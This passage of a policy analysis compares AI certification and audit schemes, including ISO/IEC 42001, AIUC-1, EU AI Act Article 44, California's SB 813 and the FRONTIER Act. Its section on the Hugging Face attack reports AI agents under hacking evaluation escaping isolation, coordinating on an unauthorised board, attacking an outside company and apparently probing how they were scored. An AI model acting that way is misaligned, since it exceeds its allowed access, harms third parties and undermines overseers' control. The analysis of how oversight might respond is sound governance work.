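Google's policy lets it add or remove authorities "as it deems appropriate and at its sole discretion". This wording is as broad as PwC's reputation clause, and the policy has no section on appeals. The *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive* shows that the version in force when Google acted against Entrust had a similar clause. The current policy also requires an authority to offer Chrome's users more value than risk, so Google could remove one that follows every rule but has hardly any customers. This requirement is related to security, because any authority on the list can put users at risk if it fails, but it gives a small authority little protection.

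Google limits this discretion by handling incidents in public. Its policy lists what Google considers after an incident, including whether the authority understands the cause, how well it has kept earlier promises and how seriously the incident affected security. Google does not discuss open incidents privately with authorities or approve their plans in advance. An authority can therefore see how Google treated others, and outsiders can object if Google treats a similar case differently. Havas had much less to compare its case with, because B Lab made decisions about controversial clients case by case.

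Google also publishes some ideas before they become rules. Its *Moving Forward, Together* describes how comments from authorities shaped its limit on how long an entry can stay on the list. Google can still adopt a rule that the authorities dislike. It asked every authority on its list to acknowledge a new version of the policy in February 2025, and all of them did, according to Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025). They may all have agreed with the changes, but it would have been hard for any of them to refuse.

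### When the browser maker has its own authority

Google announced its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, in January 2017, the same month the Symantec investigation began. A user named sahsanu started a thread titled *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* on the forum of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority. In the thread, a user half-jokingly asked whether Google's new authority explained its action against Symantec. Another replied that Symantec's failure to follow the Baseline Requirements was a more likely reason.

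The reply is persuasive for Symantec and even more so for Entrust, because Mozilla examined the same public records and also withdrew its approval. Mozilla also has some interest in the outcome, since it helped to found Let's Encrypt. But Google and Mozilla published their reasons, which competing authorities, independent researchers and Entrust's own customers could check against the incident reports. Hydrolevel had no such record to examine when its competitor's vice-president helped to draft ASME's letter about boilers.

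Public records are a weaker safeguard against leniency. Google could remove a competitor for good reasons and still forgive the same faults in its own authority, Google Trust Services. Outsiders could notice, because Google Trust Services has to file public incident reports like any other authority, and Mozilla or Apple could act against it separately. This check depends on several browser makers deciding independently, and Google's decision matters most because Chrome has a large share of users.

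Browser makers also face less risk under American competition law when they decide independently. An authority that every major browser rejects is in much the same position as Radiant, whose customers could not get gas for its heaters, but a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. The browser makers announced their decisions on Entrust separately and chose different dates, which was inconvenient for websites. Shaver asked Mozilla why it had not used Google's date. The Symantec plan would have been easier to challenge, because Google and Mozilla had discussed it together and Chromium describes it as a "consensus" across browsers.

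## AI certificates already in use: ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and the EU AI Act

Browser makers could read about Entrust's faults in public logs and incident reports. An AI company's customers can see much less about its faults, and many rely on a certificate. AI companies can already buy certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, and the EU AI Act provides for a third kind of certificate.

| Certificate | What it covers | Who issues it | Later checks |
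|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Competing certifiers, usually accredited | Yearly audits, renewal every three years |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent or group of agents | The company that wrote the standard | Tests every quarter, audit every year |
| EU AI Act, Article 44 | Certain high-risk AI systems | Certifiers designated by governments | Periodic audits, expiry after at most four or five years |

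An *AI agent* is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as answering a customer's complaint and paying a refund, often without a person checking each step.

### ISO/IEC 42001

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has a system for managing the AI it develops, supplies or uses. Auditors examine how the company handles areas such as risk, data quality, security and algorithm testing. The standard does not limit a model's capabilities, so a developer could hold the certificate while selling a model that is good at hacking, if it had assessed that risk and followed its own procedures for controlling it.

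Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the American audit firm Schellman had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. BSI has certified KPMG Australia, an accounting and consulting firm, under the same standard. Anthropic trains frontier models and KPMG mostly uses other companies' models, so the two certificates cover different kinds of work. A customer has to read the scope on the certificate to learn which activities the auditors examined. A developer's scope might include its commercial services but leave out its research.

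A certifier that runs a separate scheme for AI products can reuse the findings of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to avoid testing the same things twice.

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for certifiers (ISO, 2025). It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, and accreditation bodies can use it when deciding whether to approve a certifier. Under the standard, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or do their internal audits under any name. Its staff may teach public courses with generic content. During an audit, they may point out a weakness but may not recommend a particular solution.

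The rules also require auditors to have technical knowledge of AI, and set out how to calculate an audit's length. The certifier must carry insurance or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. It must cover personal injury as well as financial loss, but only for damage that results from a breach of the standard's organisational requirements, not from a defective product. A firm that certified a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might need a very large policy, which could leave frontier developers with few certifiers to choose from.

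BSI (2025) presented the new rules as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. It said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that AI developers provided many of these services themselves. BSI convened the British experts who worked on ISO/IEC 42006 and sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it gains if customers insist on accredited certifiers. But the conflict of interest it described is real, because a developer that audits other developers is judging its competitors or customers.

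The ISO/IEC 17021-1 rules on suspension and withdrawal apply to this certificate, as they do to any management system certificate. None of these rules would make a developer's lobbying grounds for either, although a reputation clause in the certifier's own contract might.

### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up backed by venture capital, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, and the company developed the standard with the law firm Orrick and two non-profits, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE. The standard has more than 50 controls for security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society.

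Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the steps to certification, which take most companies four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's policies and technical safeguards and help close them. Next, AIUC tests the agents with realistic attacks, such as *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that does such audits, says the evidence includes the agent's code, configuration and logs.

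AIUC's *Response to Consultation* gives an example of these controls in advice to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In the example, an agent tries to pay a refund without authority. The controls restrict the agent to approved tools, cap the rate or value of its transactions and record each tool use. The company can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its intended task.

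This is much closer to a product test than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is. KPMG (2026) obtained a certificate for its product aIQ Capture after more than 900 tests, but the certificate does not cover KPMG's other agents. A frontier developer could likewise have a customer-service agent certified without anyone testing how the developer trains or contains its most capable models.

### Retests and withdrawal

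According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), certification requires quarterly tests and an annual review of the company's legal, operational and technical controls. Quarterly tests suit AI agents because a company may replace the model behind an agent several times a year. One surprise visit every five years, the EU's rule for medical devices, would be of little use here.

Neither the alliance nor Schellman explains what happens to the certificate when an agent fails a quarterly test. AIUC might suspend it immediately or let the company fix the fault first. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser says the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he advises customers to ask for the latest test results (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). If he is right, an agent could fail a test in spring while customers still relied on an audit from the previous autumn.

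Since June 2026, companies in the alliance's public registry have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The registry would be a convenient place to publish suspensions, but if the alliance simply deleted the mark, the registry would have the same weakness as BSI's directory.

### One company, four roles

AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard and issues the certificates, so it is both scheme owner and certifier. It also approves the auditors. Before Sensiba could become a full assessor, AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. AIUC is also a relying party because it sells insurance for certified agents.

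Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too high. AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses.

The founders' argument holds for harm that the insurance covers, because a certifier that pays for the damage has an incentive that TÜV lacked when it audited PIP. But a policy has a limit and exclusions, and AIUC will care less about harm the policy doesn't cover. The incentive also weakens if AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers. A frontier developer's worst accidents could cost far more than any policy would pay, and many victims would have no contract with anyone involved.

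Insurance could also strengthen the threat of withdrawal, because a company that loses its certificate might lose its cover as well. AIUC would decide whether to withdraw the certificate while having a financial interest in the cover. It could be tempted to withdraw a company's certificate because claims in that industry had risen, even if the company's agent still passed every test. A published list of grounds for withdrawal would show whether AIUC is allowed to do this.

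A separate weakness is that AIUC's staff help the company with policies and technical fixes before the tests, then judge the result. ISO/IEC 42006 would not allow an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier to do this for its clients, but that standard does not apply to AIUC-1, so AIUC breaks no rule. The outside auditor provides some protection, and Schellman stresses that it assesses but does not advise. However, the company being audited chooses the auditor, and AIUC makes the final decision.

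The company also controls the scope. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the company decides what counts as one and which tools and data to include. He advises customers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, since a certificate for "the agent" may not cover the one they are buying. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, so it could presumably add one to its own standard.

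### The accountants' arrangement

In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered on a service that combines AIUC-1 with *SOC 2*, a type of report under AICPA rules in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported their claim that the service is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

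AIUC-1 complements SOC 2 by testing for risks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, which SOC 2 was not written to address. An accountant's report can describe exceptions, so a company with a minor fault may get a qualified report, whereas a certifier could only grant or refuse a certificate.

The arrangement may make AIUC-1 harder for American companies to avoid, because many business customers already ask for SOC 2 reports. It doesn't seem to have changed who supervises AIUC-1's auditors, because Sensiba still described AIUC as the accrediting body two weeks after the announcement.

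### Article 44 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Few of their providers will need a certificate. Most providers of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses assess themselves. The main exception is providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, who must go to a notified body unless they have fully applied the EU's recognised standards. If AI is part of a product that already needs a notified body's approval, the same body checks the AI.

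Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for systems on the list of high-risk uses. The notified body can extend it, up to the same limit, after a new assessment. A provider that substantially modifies its system must have it assessed again, even if the certificate hasn't expired.

If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must take account of proportionality and give reasons for its decision.

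The wording of Article 44 is close to that of the old medical devices directive. In the PIP case, the EU court derived a "duty to be alert" from that directive, so it could well read the same duty into Article 44. A notified body that saw signs of a fault in a face-recognition system would then have to investigate, even between scheduled audits.

Article 44 of the EU AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, including decisions on certificates. It does not specify who hears the appeal, how quickly, or whether the certificate stays in force meanwhile. A face-recognition system whose certificate was suspended could be off the market for months before its provider won an appeal.

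The article protects providers fairly well against withdrawal for unrelated reasons. The Act's requirements concern the system itself, including its data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. A notified body that withdrew a certificate over lobbying would have to give a written reason that is not among those requirements. Notified bodies must also report suspensions and withdrawals to the public authority that oversees them and to other notified bodies, so a provider could not take a failed system to another certifier without that certifier knowing.

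These certificates do not cover developers of general-purpose models as such. Under a separate chapter of the Act, the European Commission supervises those developers directly, without a notified body, and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. If a company builds a face-recognition system on a frontier developer's model, the company needs the certificate, and the developer would need one only if it sold such a system itself.

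The article is still largely untested. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation was supposed to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

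OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

It is unclear whether any certifier reviewed a certificate because of the attack. Certifiers rarely announce reviews, and a developer that satisfied its auditor would have no reason to publicise the review. The schemes' rules do partly show what should happen when a certified developer has such an accident.

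The first thing to check on an **ISO/IEC 42001** certificate is its scope. If it covers only the developer's commercial services, an internal evaluation may fall outside it, and the certifier would have to show that the same weakness affected those services. If the scope includes developing and testing models, the attack is clearly relevant. An intrusion into another company would be a strong reason for the certifier to visit at short notice.

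A sound management system reduces accidents but does not prevent all of them, so the attack would not prove that the system had failed. The auditors would need to find out whether the developer had assessed the risk of agents escaping, tested its barriers and assigned someone to watch the agents. The developer's delay in learning of the attack would probably matter more than the escape. A developer that learns of an attack by its own agents about a week after it ended, when the victim has already made it public, has reason to doubt its monitoring. If the auditors found that nobody had been responsible for watching the agents, that would look like a major nonconformity and could justify suspending the certificate.

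Withdrawal would be harder to justify at first, because the developer gets time to correct the fault. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. A certifier would want to see what changed during such a pause. If similar escapes followed, the certifier could cite the pattern as grounds for withdrawal, as Google did with Entrust.

**AIUC-1.** The agents in the evaluation were not a customer product, so an AIUC-1 certificate would probably not have covered them. If the developer also sold a certified coding agent based on the same model, the attack would not show that the coding agent was unsafe, because it would have different tools, permissions and limits. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that testing a model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under control, and the same reasoning applies to an accident involving the model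 in a different setting.

But AIUC also recommended that banks reassess an AI system after a material incident or near miss, or when someone discovers a new capability. It preferred a targeted reassessment if the bank could show that the rest of the system was unaffected. This was advice to banks, not a rule of AIUC-1. If AIUC followed the same advice as a certifier, it would promptly retest the coding agent for the behaviour seen in the attack, such as contacting other agents through unauthorised channels, but would not retest the privacy controls.

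If the certified agent itself had broken into another company, AIUC would have good grounds to suspend the certificate before the next quarterly test. AIUC-1 tests for unauthorised actions, so the agent would have failed in an area that the certificate covers.

**The EU AI Act.** Article 44 would not apply, since a hacking evaluation is not one of the Act's high-risk uses and no notified body would have certified it. A face-recognition system built on the same model might need a new security review, but the attack alone would not show that the system had stopped meeting the requirements. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission would issue any order to restrict the model.

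The three schemes therefore mostly don't cover an accident of this kind. The EU certificate and AIUC-1 are specific about a system or an agent, but only one that a company sells or deploys. ISO/IEC 42001 can cover a developer's internal testing, but it gives the developer much freedom to decide what level of risk is acceptable. A customer who saw all three certificates could still know very little about how securely the developer tests its most dangerous models.

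### The auditors' complaints

In November 2026, two auditors publicly criticised the market they work in. One of them, Schellman's chief executive Avani Desai, objected that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement among leading AI companies, calls for independent assessments without defining who may do them or what independence requires (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). She argued that two developers could both keep the promise even if one assessment was thorough and the other superficial. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* also found that the accord names no auditors and sets no detailed technical standards.

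She described how an evaluator might agree to a narrow scope, run its tests and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. She wanted evaluators to have minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships before they start, publish their methods and submit their work to outside review. She also wanted them to be free to report findings that the developer disputes.

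Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, as the column discloses. It would benefit from rules that favoured accreditation, because they would exclude some of its competitors. It has also certified Anthropic, which signed the accord. But her complaint about the missing definitions is correct, as the accord's text shows.

Desai wrote that a firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls it reviews. That standard also raises doubts about a scheme in which Schellman takes part, because AIUC helps companies fix their controls before testing them. She still called AIUC's arrangement with the AICPA "a promising step", but added that better methods alone cannot guarantee credible results.

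Three days later, a commentary by another auditor, apparently Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, called for rules for "people like me". Its summary acknowledges that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones, as well as protecting the public (Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026)). Italy's minimum fee for certifying builders addressed the same problem of undercutting.

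Both auditors focused on who should be allowed to assess a developer. Stricter entry rules would help keep out auditors who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest, but they would not specify when a qualified auditor must act against a client or on what grounds it may do so.

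## American AI audit laws and bills: who can lose approval

American legislators have also concentrated on who may assess an AI developer. Under most of their plans, a government approves private auditors, usually called *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), and can later withdraw its approval. In some plans, the IVO certifies developers or their models, so a developer can lose the IVO's approval too. California's legislators began in 2025 with a plan that included both kinds of withdrawal, but the law they passed in 2026 covers only the withdrawal of an IVO's approval by the government.

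### Dean Ball's proposal

In 2025 Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, proposed that states license private bodies to set safety and security standards for AI developers. Joining would be voluntary. Each body would audit its members once a year and certify those that met its standards. In return, certified developers would gain a *safe harbour* (conditional protection from legal liability) against tort claims, which are lawsuits over injuries and other civil wrongs. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a discussion of the proposal, limits the safe harbour to harm that other people cause by misusing a model. Neither version would protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

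The private body could end a developer's safe harbour if the developer stopped complying with the standards. The state could end the private body's licence if the body was negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

A safe harbour gives a certifier much more leverage than an ordinary certificate does. A developer facing claims worth billions of dollars would have good reason to accept almost any demand from the certifier that protected it. The certifier would also write the standards, so it could add a rule about political donations and revoke the certificates of developers that broke it. The state could refuse to renew the certifier's licence, and the developer could move to another certifier, but both would take time.

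Ball expected the state's power over licences to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. If a body lost its licence, every developer it had certified would lose the safe harbour, so developers would want a certifier that the state was unlikely to punish. But a careful developer could lose its protection because its certifier had done favours for a competitor. A state might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the industry's developers. Browser makers had the same difficulty with large certificate authorities until they adopted cut-off dates.

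### How SB 813 changed

The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. It sponsored California's SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions. The 2025 versions used "multistakeholder regulatory organization" for what later versions call an IVO.

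| Version | Who approves auditors | When an auditor can lose approval | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Five grounds, including significant harm from a certified model | A certificate is a defence to liability |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | The same five grounds | A certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New state commission | Five grounds, with a narrower one for harm | Apparently none |
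| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | After a procedure that must consider six matters | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The first version of SB 813 was close to Ball's proposal. Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes it as offering "civil immunity" for harm from certified AI, and the law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield". The May version offered much weaker protection. According to Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could rebut this with evidence.

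The appropriations committee held back California's SB 813 on 23 May 2025 (Plural Policy, 2025). McNerney revived it with amendments dated 5 January 2026 (summarised in Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The amendments seem to have removed the presumption. The Senate passed the bill on 27 January (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 813*, 2026).

### Decertifying a model

The 2025 and January 2026 versions of the bill required an auditor to decertify any model that did not meet "the requirements prescribed by" that auditor. The bill did not mention milder responses, such as more frequent surveillance, which a certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 can choose. The January version was slightly less strict because it implied that a developer would get a chance to make corrections. When choosing auditors, the commission would consider their procedures for revoking certification if a developer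 failed to make mandatory corrections in time.

An auditor would have written its own requirements, and the state could not have modified its plan. The auditor could therefore have added criteria, but the state would have had to judge whether the plan would prevent injury and property damage, so a rule against lobbying would have been hard to justify.

The 2025 versions protected a developer only if an auditor had certified the model "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". If a model injured one person on Sunday, an auditor decertified it on Monday, and it injured another person on Tuesday, the developer could use the certificate only against the first victim, even if the model had not changed. A wrongful decertification could therefore cost a developer a great deal within days. An auditor that was slow to decertify a dangerous model would have harmed victims more than TÜV harmed PIP's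 victims, because the delay would also have made it harder for them to sue the developer.

Under the 2025 version, the state could revoke an auditor's designation if a model the auditor had certified caused "a significant harm", even if the auditor had done nothing wrong. The January version required a material harm "of the type the IVO [the auditor] is designated by the state to verify". An auditor approved to check cybersecurity would therefore not have lost its designation over bad medical advice from a model it had certified. The January version still did not require the auditor to be at fault.

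The other four grounds were the same in both years, and none would have let the state punish an auditor for its politics. The state could act if an auditor's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate, if the auditor systematically failed to follow the plan, if a material change compromised the auditor's independence from the AI industry, or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

### The law California enacted

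Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency will designate auditors as IVOs if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the requirements.

An AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished, reported that SB 813 had failed. In fact, Newsom signed the bill, though the legislature had dropped the liability shield that the essay described. The announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the framework the first of its kind in the nation, which is doubtful because Connecticut had passed a law on IVOs in the spring.

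No developer needs an IVO's approval to train or sell a model in California. The enacted text does not provide for certifying models or require anyone to decertify them. An IVO can still sell certificates under a private contract, but a developer that lost one would have to challenge the loss under the contract, trademark and competition law, or California's fair procedure doctrine. SB 813 does little to support a fair procedure claim, because it gives certificate holders no legal advantage that would create the market power the doctrine requires.

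In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor has performed an audit under a standard the agency identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The wording covers both failed and passed audits, so an injured person might use a failed audit to show that the developer knew of a fault. It also doesn't expressly require the auditor to have been an IVO. If an IVO lost its designation, its earlier audits would presumably still be relevant, although the injured person's lawyer would certainly point out the loss.

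### Six matters, one of them open-ended

The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. They must allow it to consider:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence of the IVO"
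- lapses in cybersecurity.

Most of these concern how well the IVO does its work. The clause on conduct is broader and could reach behaviour outside any audit. If an IVO's director campaigned for a ban on frontier models while her staff were auditing a frontier developer, the developer might reasonably doubt her objectivity. But a developer unhappy with its report could make the same complaint about an auditor who had only given evidence in favour of a safety bill.

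The clause is still narrower than the reputation clauses of SGS and PwC. The agency must have reasonable doubts about one of three qualities that an auditor needs, so embarrassing the state is not sufficient grounds. The agency is also a public authority, so the First Amendment would limit its power to punish an auditor for its opinions.

The statute does not make the list of six problems exhaustive or require the agency to end a designation when one of them occurs. It sets no notice period and provides no appeal, but the agency could add both when it writes the procedures.

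BSA, a software industry association whose members include companies that might have to pay for audits, objected that the bill contained few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs. Without a minimum standard of competence, an IVO cannot easily tell how competent it must be to keep its designation. The law requires the agency to publish criteria, so the standard may be clearer by 2028.

The agency must also consult working groups that include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". These engineers know how to test frontier models, but they may also know which criteria would exclude a strict auditor. In *Hydrolevel*, a competitor's employee used his place on a standards committee to obtain a damaging interpretation. Including engineers from several competing companies should make such misuse harder, unless they all want lenient auditors.

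A June 2026 version of the bill had a different structure, with two tiers of standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes one tier for minimum legal compliance and a higher tier, which IVOs would have assessed, for systems that substantially exceed that minimum. The June version would also have taken effect only if the legislature passed AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, but the enacted law does not depend on AB 1405.

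### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would require the largest AI developers to undergo independent assessment. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and the House referred it to committee.

The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates:

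| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit by a third party |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The yearly audit tests whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. An IVO must also judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. This would leave a developer less free to decide what risk is acceptable than it is under ISO/IEC 42001.

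The IVO judges *catastrophic risk*, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. An IVO could not hold a developer's labour relations or political donations against it, because they have no bearing on such incidents.

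### When an IVO must lose its licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs and would have to write regulations that require revocation on at least six findings:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- it has departed from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work
- a material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry
- models it verified have not achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"
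- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has not met its obligations under section 5 of the bill, which covers assessments.

Four of these closely follow the early versions of SB 813. The main difference is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke approval, while those versions would have let California's Attorney General decide whether to do so.

Compulsory revocation prevents the government from sparing an IVO that the largest developers like. But the last finding could be too severe, because section 5 contains many deadlines and the finding covers small breaches as well as serious ones. Read literally, it would strip an IVO of its licence for sending one report a day late. The Under Secretary could probably soften this, since the regulations must also cover circumstances that require corrective action. Google let Entrust's small faults accumulate before acting, which was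 slow but allowed it to judge how Entrust responded.

The finding about risk is the hardest to apply. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $5 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 expects $1 billion of harm, which is less than the benefits. If the Under Secretary later puts the chance at 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion and the IVO must lose its licence. Both estimates could be honest, because nobody has much experience of such catastrophes.

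An IVO keeps its licence if it can show that it reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections. It must also show that the failure resulted from the developer not making them, and not from any fault in its own work. The exception implies that "verified" here means little more than "assessed", because an IVO that had reported a serious weakness is unlikely to have given its approval.

This gives an IVO a strong reason to report bad news. If TÜV had worked under such a rule, it could have protected itself by reporting the missing gel purchases and recommending a surprise inspection. The rule also encourages an IVO to list every conceivable weakness so that it can later point to the right one, which may make the few important warnings hard for a regulator to find. The requirement to recommend adequate corrections limits this somewhat, since a vague warning would not be enough.

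The exception does not help an IVO that could not have found the weakness. If a developer hid test results so well that no reasonable auditor would discover them, the IVO would still have failed to report the problem. The French courts were more lenient, because they did not blame TÜV for everything PIP had hidden.

The bill is far more lenient on liability. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the plaintiff showed by "clear and convincing evidence" that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Carelessness of the kind the French courts found in TÜV could therefore lead to an IVO losing its licence but would not entitle victims to compensation from it. The immunity depends on whether the IVO had a licence when it made the assessment, so losing the licence later would not help victims.

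The bill gives an IVO no special right to appeal a revocation, although the IVO could probably challenge it under general federal administrative law. The bill also sets no grace period for the IVO's clients, who must have a licensed IVO and can face penalties of up to $1 million a day without one. The regulations could add a grace period, like the 90 days that RSPO allows when a certifier loses its accreditation. A grace period would matter if only two or three IVOs were qualified to assess the largest developers.

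### What follows an adverse assessment

The bill does not provide for a certificate that an IVO could withdraw. The IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least once every six months. If it learns between these reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. Each report starts a series of deadlines:

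| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the IVO how it will respond | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| IVO says whether the response is adequate | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |

A developer that misses these steps, or refuses the IVO access, faces penalties of up to $1 million a day. But section 5 does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections. The developer could apparently reply that it disagrees with the IVO and plans to do nothing, as long as it passes on the IVO's opinion. The regulations might close this gap.

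Since correction isn't compulsory, the developer's main incentive to fix a problem is publicity. It must publish each regular report within 30 days, with redactions to protect interests such as trade secrets and security. Readers could learn more from such a report than from a certificate. Reporting also gives an IVO less room to pressure a developer arbitrarily. An IVO that wanted to punish a developer for lobbying would have to invent a safety problem, and the bill prohibits it from knowingly making material misrepresentations. The immunity covers only claims connected with a catastrophe, so it would probably not stop the developer from suing over a dishonest report.

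However, the duty to publish covers only regular reports. If an IVO withdrew a favourable finding in a supplemental report, customers might not learn of it until the next regular report, up to six months later. They also could not get the supplemental report through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts these documents. ISO/IEC 17021-1 certifiers often publicise withdrawals poorly, and the bill would create the same problem where the dangers are greater.

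The scheme is wider in scope than the three kinds of certificate already in use, which would mostly not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face. An IVO's assessment includes a developer's internal use of its models. If the attack counted as a loss of control, the developer would have had to report it to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The Under Secretary could then have ordered an extra assessment before the next regular one.

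### Emergency orders

If an IVO, a private auditor, finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, not the IVO, can then suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use.

Notice periods are fairer to developers but slow certifiers down, and the procedure addresses this conflict. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too immediate. The first order is provisional and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, and bears the burden of justifying the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or sooner if the Secretary issues a final order or seven days pass after the Secretary's decision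 on the hearing request.

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. The developer can challenge the order in a federal court in Washington, but it normally stays in force during the challenge. These rules, with their fixed deadlines, protect a developer more than Article 44 of the EU AI Act does.

The order would also have to state the conditions for ending it, making it harder for the Secretary to add unrelated demands once the developer was under pressure. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would not necessarily have prevented the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic, because the Pentagon relied on a different kind of risk.

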